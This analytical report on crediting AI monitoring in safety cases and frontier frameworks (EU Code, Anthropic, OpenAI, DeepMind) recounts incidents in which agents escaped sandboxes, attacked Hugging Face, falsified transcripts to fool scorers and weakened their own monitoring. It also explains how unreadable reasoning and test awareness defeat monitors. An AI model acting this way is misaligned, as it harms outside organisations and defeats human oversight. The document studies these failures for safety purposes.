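In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, so the replay may also count a later event as the escape.

A real case from September is better evidence because it includes a response. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. The response was a large improvement on July, but a single success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

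### The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July

The Hugging Face attack prompted similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, as ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

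At both Anthropic and OpenAI, tests of hacking ability harmed outside organisations. Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through controls using previously unknown flaws. The remedies differ because a developer can find a wrong setting by checking before each test but cannot check for an unknown flaw in the same way. The delay was similar or longer at Anthropic, where more than three months may have passed between the earliest breach and its disclosure. This interval does not measure how quickly Anthropic's monitoring worked, because disclosure can come well after discovery.

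Published incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how much monitoring misses. In September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected model behaviour and warned that they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI also knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but chose not to disclose it. The number of public reports therefore depends on how often models misbehave, how often anyone notices and how often a company discloses it.

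### Research runs and released products

These were training and evaluation runs, some with safeguards deliberately off. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual cyber classifiers off. An assessor therefore cannot apply July's rate of misbehaviour to customers' use of a product.

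OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and software for the Codex coding agent cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the rate in the research setup. A second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. METR did not examine the safeguards but thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

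A reduction to less than 1 per cent is more than a 100-fold drop, but most of that comes from the model trying less often, which is a separate protection from catching it when it tries. OpenAI also measured the reduction in another version of ExploitGym. A model that behaves well there because it recognises a safety test might not behave well in a customer's system.

GPT-5.6 Sol's training alone did not keep it from taking part in the attack when its safeguards were reduced. A developer that wants to rely on the product's safeguards therefore has to show that they run wherever customers can use the model. The alert of 27 June also matters for products, because a company that explains away one alarm may explain away others.

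### How one ability can defeat both the test and the monitor

A hacking test measures an ability that agents can also use to break the test's own containment. In July, the agents used their skill at finding software flaws to escape their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold them, and later to gain access to credentials for security tools. The models that scored best posed the greatest risk to containment and monitoring.

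The same problem can arise without hacking. Evaluators often judge a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and monitors read the same kind of text. If that reasoning becomes less informative, both lose evidence. Being able to recognise tests can also help a model get past both the test and the monitor. As such abilities grow, tests miss more dangerous cases and monitors catch a smaller share of the cases that tests missed.

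To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that a test and a monitor each catch 90 per cent of the dangerous cases in which the model's reasoning reveals its plan, but only 20 per cent of the others. Within each group, their misses are independent, and the monitor covers every case and responds immediately.

| Cases in which the reasoning reveals the plan | Cases the test misses | Cases both miss | Monitor's credit factor, assuming independence | Monitor's actual credit factor |
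|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 1.6% | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 17% | 7.3% | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 45% | 33% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

When the readable share falls from 99 to 50 per cent, the test misses about four times as many cases, so the developer needs the monitor to catch more. But the monitor's credit factor also falls, from 6.6 to 1.4, so a limit based on the old factor would be too loose.

### GPT-6 Astra and awareness of tests

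OpenAI said in September 2026 that reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it released that month. This fits the argument that reasoning becomes less readable as capability rises, although one model cannot show a general trend. How much less credit monitoring should get depends on how many dangerous cases had shown up only in the reasoning. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, so monitoring can still catch suspicious actions when the reasoning is uninformative.

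Training is one known cause of unreadable reasoning. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), OpenAI found that a second model could catch cheating by reading the first one's reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it continued most of the misbehaviour and learned to hide its intent. A developer that trains a model on its monitor's findings can therefore make the monitor less effective. The risk is greater if the developer's evaluations rely on the same reasoning.

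The evidence on evaluation awareness is less direct. METR had already worried that Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise many of its alignment tests. The agents in ExploitGym clearly knew they were being tested, and they reasoned at length about how the scorer worked. They still cheated, and did so openly in their written reasoning, even while acknowledging that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task.

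The agents tried to deceive the scorer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, recording different actions from the ones they had taken. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR examined, but the two accounts may concern different logs.

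METR could still follow what happened because the agents did not tamper with their reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In every case METR saw, the agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The July events are therefore good evidence that agents can recognise a test and falsify records, but weak evidence that they would use those skills to hide from a monitor. Later reports come closer to showing that they would. The September disclosures described an unreleased model that wrote instructions telling an agent to conceal its cheating, and in October OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

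### Better monitors and other signals

Monitors also improve as models become more capable, because a developer can use its newest model to review the others. In the invented example, suppose a stronger reviewer catches 40 per cent instead of 20 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning reveals nothing. If half of all cases are readable, its credit factor rises from 1.4 to 1.8, which does not make up for the loss of readability.

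A stronger reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. METR had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. The reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign of deliberate lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

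Monitoring signals that do not depend on the model's reasoning is a better solution. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July each came from network activity, a failed service or unusual account use. If a monitor of such signals caught 70 per cent of dangerous cases, however the model reasoned, adding it would multiply every factor in the last column of the table by about 3.3. The lowest factor would rise from 1.4 to 4.6.

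OpenAI's expanded system uses several such signals. Activation probes check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, although the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In sensitive work, an automated investigation compares an agent's transcript with network logs, which could expose a falsified record. But NDTV Profit reports that the largest training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer. This doesn't necessarily reduce detection, because the reviewer then reads everything, but it makes oversight of these runs depend more on the reviewer.

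The figure of 3.3 holds only while agents cannot reach the equipment that records their actions. An agent that controls a network might alter its logs or disable its sensors. The agents of 19 July had obtained credentials for some of those sensors, though OpenAI reports no evidence that they used the credentials this way. The shared-cause argument is therefore strongest against monitors that read only reasoning. Other signals can preserve much of the credit if the developer keeps them out of the agents' reach and retests this with each more capable model.

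### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because it does not yet know how to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

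The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Developers would monitor training runs live with a system that misses few dangerous actions, and would automatically pause a run before it led to harm. They would store transcripts where nobody could alter them, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. Automatic graders would not see the model's reasoning. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, and a developer would need a separate argument for internal or public use.

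OpenAI also plans a monitoring safety case for each category of workload. Separate cases make sense because good results in one category can hide missing protection in another, as happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Each case for giving monitoring credit would have to begin with a complete list of the runs it covered. The model version that OpenAI found on 29 July shows how easily a company can overlook a run. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that about 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring. If the same share of dangerous actions was eligible,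 the credit factor could not exceed 4 at the lower figure or about 17 at the higher one.

The case would also need a detection rate for behaviour that the evaluations had missed, which replaying the events of July cannot provide. To measure it, OpenAI could have a separate team create new incidents, including some in which the agent's reasoning shows no sign of the behaviour and some in which several agents each do a small part. METR found that the agents in July achieved things together that they probably could not have achieved alone, so testing or monitoring one agent at a time may miss what a group can do.

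To test the response, the developer would have to run exercises in which an alarm has a plausible innocent explanation, as it did on 27 June, and record whether staff stop the run. Automation could remove the need for staff to judge some alarms. By November, OpenAI had set its systems to stop work automatically if monitoring detected that a model in training had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This removes the human delay for one clear type of breach, but staff would still have to decide how to respond to ambiguous behaviour inside the sandbox.

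Finally, the developer would have to state in its case when the evidence expires. If a new model's reasoning is less readable, or it recognises tests more often, the old detection rate no longer applies. The developer could set a minimum level of monitorability and, if a model falls below it, give monitoring no credit until it has repeated the exercises.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether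 the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last question affects the other three because, if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable signs, clean tests and clean records of use would both be weaker evidence that it had not done so.

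## How the EU Code of Practice and company frameworks count monitoring

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could do large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. That month CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Independent experts led the drafting, and their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* presents the chapter as one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

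### The Code's safety margin

Companies that sign the Code set risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers have to be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, although a company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. That decision has to include a safety margin appropriate to the risk, but the Code gives no figure for it.

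The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for weaknesses in the assessment, such as evaluators failing to draw out the model's full ability. It must also allow for safeguards that people bypass or switch off, as Anthropic accidentally did on its contractor platforms.

The Code does not specify whether monitoring can shrink this margin. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, so a company may count monitoring as a safeguard and lower its estimate of the risk. But the margin must cover doubts about safeguards, so a company that relies more on monitoring needs a larger allowance for the chance that monitoring fails.

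Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would cause 0.1 serious incidents a year without monitoring, and that the company accepts up to 0.02. Its tests suggest that monitoring has a credit factor of 10, so it estimates 0.01 incidents a year. But if the true factor could plausibly be as low as 4, the risk could be 0.025, and the company should not release the model. After more tests, the company can rule out any factor below 7. The highest plausible risk is now about 0.014, which is acceptable.

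Better evidence about monitoring has reduced the margin the company needs for doubtful safeguards, but not the margin it needs for weak elicitation. If the evaluators missed enough that the risk without monitoring could be 0.2, monitoring that reduces the risk by a factor of 7 still leaves about 0.029. Monitoring might also reduce the risk by less than that in the cases the evaluators missed.

### The duty to monitor after release

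Once a model is on the market, signatories have to gather information about its capabilities, behaviour and effects, for example from incident reports, bug bounties and usage logs, to check whether its risks are still acceptable. If they are not, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code has no provision that allows a smaller safety margin when monitoring has found no problems.

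A monitoring record could still matter indirectly, because the company has to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If monitoring shows that the evaluations of three earlier models missed little, the company has some reason to expect a small error for the fourth, provided the monitoring could have detected what the evaluations missed. The record has to come from earlier models or limited trials, because a new model has no history of public use when the company assesses it. The law firm Kennedys says the company should complete a full risk assessment and mitigation process before it puts a model on the market.

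Signatories also accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They recognise that it is important to continuously assess whether their safeguards work. Testing a monitor only once, before release, would not meet that standard.

### What companies compare with their limits

The table compares the Code with three company frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, current since July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

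| Framework | What the company compares with its threshold | What it weighs before release | Evidence that safeguards work | Findings after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Capability, with other measures if useful | Risk after safeguards, with a safety margin | Continuing assessment | Can force restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Anthropic | Capability and, for some risks, how people use the model | Risk after safeguards, set against benefits | A discussion of effectiveness, with no required detection rate | Feed into a report every three to six months |
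| OpenAI | Capability | Risk after safeguards | A report on how well each safeguard works | A significant change in how people can use the model prompts a new review |
| Google DeepMind | Capability without safeguards | A safety case that includes the safeguards | Tests of the safeguards and research on threats | The company can revise the safety case and the safeguards |

The EU Code of Practice and the three company frameworks all use capability to decide when a model needs stronger protection, then consider the risk that remains after safeguards to decide whether to release it. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released. None of the three company frameworks has a rule that allows or forbids using monitoring to justify a smaller safety margin.

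Anthropic comes close to letting monitoring replace another safeguard. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers restrict what a model will do, quickly detect and act on misuse, or both. They should also make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures for long. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

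### How Anthropic's margin lost its number

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute for its evaluations. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model and also counts improvements in algorithms. If a model passed, one with six times its effective compute was supposed to still be below the danger threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how much further scaling and research would improve a model. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also records that evaluations in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic did not cite monitoring as a reason for the change.

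The same 2024 version did let monitoring replace a different requirement. Before general release of a model that needed stronger safeguards, the safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required both access controls and monitoring. That substitution is reasonable only if the company knows who has the exemption and monitors their traffic, and neither was true on the contractor platforms.

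The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Anthropic says that under its original commitments, it should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented its full set of safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

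According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, some people will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but Anthropic could always revise its policy. A company with that freedom can loosen a limit by rewriting it, without stating how much credit it has given to a safeguard such as monitoring.

### Counting monitoring in the threshold and again as a safeguard

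A company counts monitoring twice if it sets a capability limit higher because it expects to monitor models after release, then credits the same monitoring again when a model crosses that limit.

The developer in the invented pathogen example raised its limit from 50 to 56 because monitoring had a credit factor of 2.8. Suppose its next model scores 62. Expected harm doubles with every 4 points, so a model 6 points over the new limit carries about 2.8 times the accepted harm. The developer applies the credit factor of 2.8 again, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

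But the limit of 56 was acceptable only because monitoring was already running. The new model scores 12 points above the original limit of 50, so its expected harm is 8 times the accepted level without monitoring and about 2.8 times with it. The company has counted the reduction from monitoring twice, once to raise the limit to 56 and again to justify exceeding it. As a result, it has released a model that scores above 60, the level its biologists consider dangerous.

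Google DeepMind avoids the problem for most risks by defining its thresholds as capability levels that would be dangerous without safeguards. For models that might plan around human control, the second threshold instead assumes that automated monitoring, the safeguard for the first, is already in place. This is also consistent, as long as the company does not count the same monitoring again when a model reaches the second threshold.

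Anthropic's policy on sabotage leaves more room for counting monitoring twice. It lists evidence a developer might offer, including tests showing that its models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Whether anyone notices depends partly on monitoring, which Anthropic lists as a separate part of the case. If a developer tested its model with the monitor switched on, found that the model was always caught and concluded that it lacked the ability, that conclusion would already rely on the monitor, and citing monitoring separately would count it again.

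The threshold covers AI systems that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and restricting access is also one of the recommended safeguards. A company could restrict a model's access to keep it below the threshold, or count the restriction as a safeguard when judging a model above the threshold, but not both.

Double counting is harder to spot when experts set a threshold by judgement. An expert asked how capable a model must be to endanger the public may picture today's world, in which companies suspend suspicious accounts. The company should ask its experts to write down which safeguards they assumed.

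### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the old threshold covered models that could significantly help attackers. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise now needed to develop such weapons.

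Under Anthropic's definition, the attackers are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must let them complete the whole project, from design to dissemination, when they would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's. To judge whether the team would otherwise need a specialist, Anthropic assumes it has access to only the best AI models of 2023, so help from more recent models does not raise the baseline.

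iXBT calls the change a softening, and on its wording it is. A model that halved the time such a team needed, but still left it dependent on a specialist, could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. The new definition is also more precise, because "significantly" could mean almost anything. Anthropic kept the phrase "significantly help" in its threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with only basic technical training. A model below the new threshold may therefore still need Anthropic's existing classifiers and access controls.

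Anthropic's only stated reason for the change, in the policy's changelog and on its public update page, is to "better track the threat model of concern". Neither document mentions monitoring, so neither is evidence that Anthropic moved this limit because it trusted its monitoring, or that it counted monitoring twice.

Monitoring would also be a poor reason for such a change. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and the teams covered by this threshold are the users most able to do that. A detection rate measured on novices would overstate how often Anthropic's monitors would catch these teams.

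### Outside assessments of company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

One group of criteria covers the safeguards a company promises and how it keeps checking their results against levels set in advance. The median score for this group was 21 per cent. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so stronger commitments already existed, but no company had adopted them all.

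Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each capability threshold with a threshold for the safeguards. For example, a company might promise that once a model scores above 50 on a pathogen test, its monitor must flag at least 80 per cent of the successful jailbreaks that a separate team produces. The company would also explain why that rate keeps the remaining risk below the level it accepts. Outsiders could then see how much the company relies on monitoring and whether the monitor performs well enough to justify it.

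No company came close to making this possible. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how they would be measured. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a log, but its one-line reason for the new weapons threshold does not show which of these that change was.

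The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also involve judgement, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

Safety cases could fill some of these gaps by requiring a developer to argue that its safeguards are enough. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term but follow little of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they passed their tests.

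The criticism applies to monitoring because a safety case written for the day of release can only forecast how well monitoring will work. If nobody revises the case when the monitor changes or an alarm goes unanswered, monitoring keeps the credit it was given at release. Feakins and colleagues call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". The criticism applies less to the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because its developer keeps testing after release and has a month to correct a deployment that becomes too risky. But that case starts with a model that already exists, so it barely covers training choices that would make monitoring easier.

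Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case into parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect one another. OpenAI plans separate cases for its training runs and for each kind of workload, so someone will have to check that it has not counted the same protection in two cases.

### Who judges the credit

One argument for flexible credit is that a strict limit would block useful research, since dangerous knowledge is often useful too. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A strict limit on biological ability would deny a model's help to every researcher, even if the developer had vetted their laboratory and logged every request. It would also give companies less reason to pay for good monitoring, since better monitoring would never allow them to release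 a more capable model.

This is a good argument for counting monitoring when a developer decides whether to release a model, but a weaker one for raising the threshold. Under all four frameworks, a developer can already release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but it has to examine how well those safeguards work first. With a higher threshold, some models would never get that examination.

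The case against flexible credit is that the developer judges its own monitoring. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on how its risks compare with those of other developers.

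Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore give monitoring generous credit in a report with few redactions, and no outsider would have to check it unless the trust asked for a review. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

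Anthropic does seek criticism voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR as questioning the method of a risk report but agreeing that the risk was low. A reviewer can reasonably hold both views, but they leave open how much credit each safeguard deserves, because that depends on the method.

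For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to iXBT, the model's assessment was that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Although the exercise exposed omissions, a model cannot independently judge a report on the risks of models like itself.

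Anthropic also judges some of the tests of its own safeguards. In February, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties on its biological classifiers that ran from April to September. This could be valuable evidence because hundreds of people have taken part in the bounty, but Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and decided that it had met the goal.

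Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train new frontier models or use them internally. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would also have access to a company's internal operations.

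In a list that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, complained that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the US government to block a model. thezvi considered the draft stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others.

Even a regulator with the power to block releases would need its own evidence of what the monitoring covers, since Anthropic left the contractor platforms out of its February 2026 account. Evaluators with access to internal systems could test coverage themselves and check whether the company had already counted on the monitor when it set its threshold.
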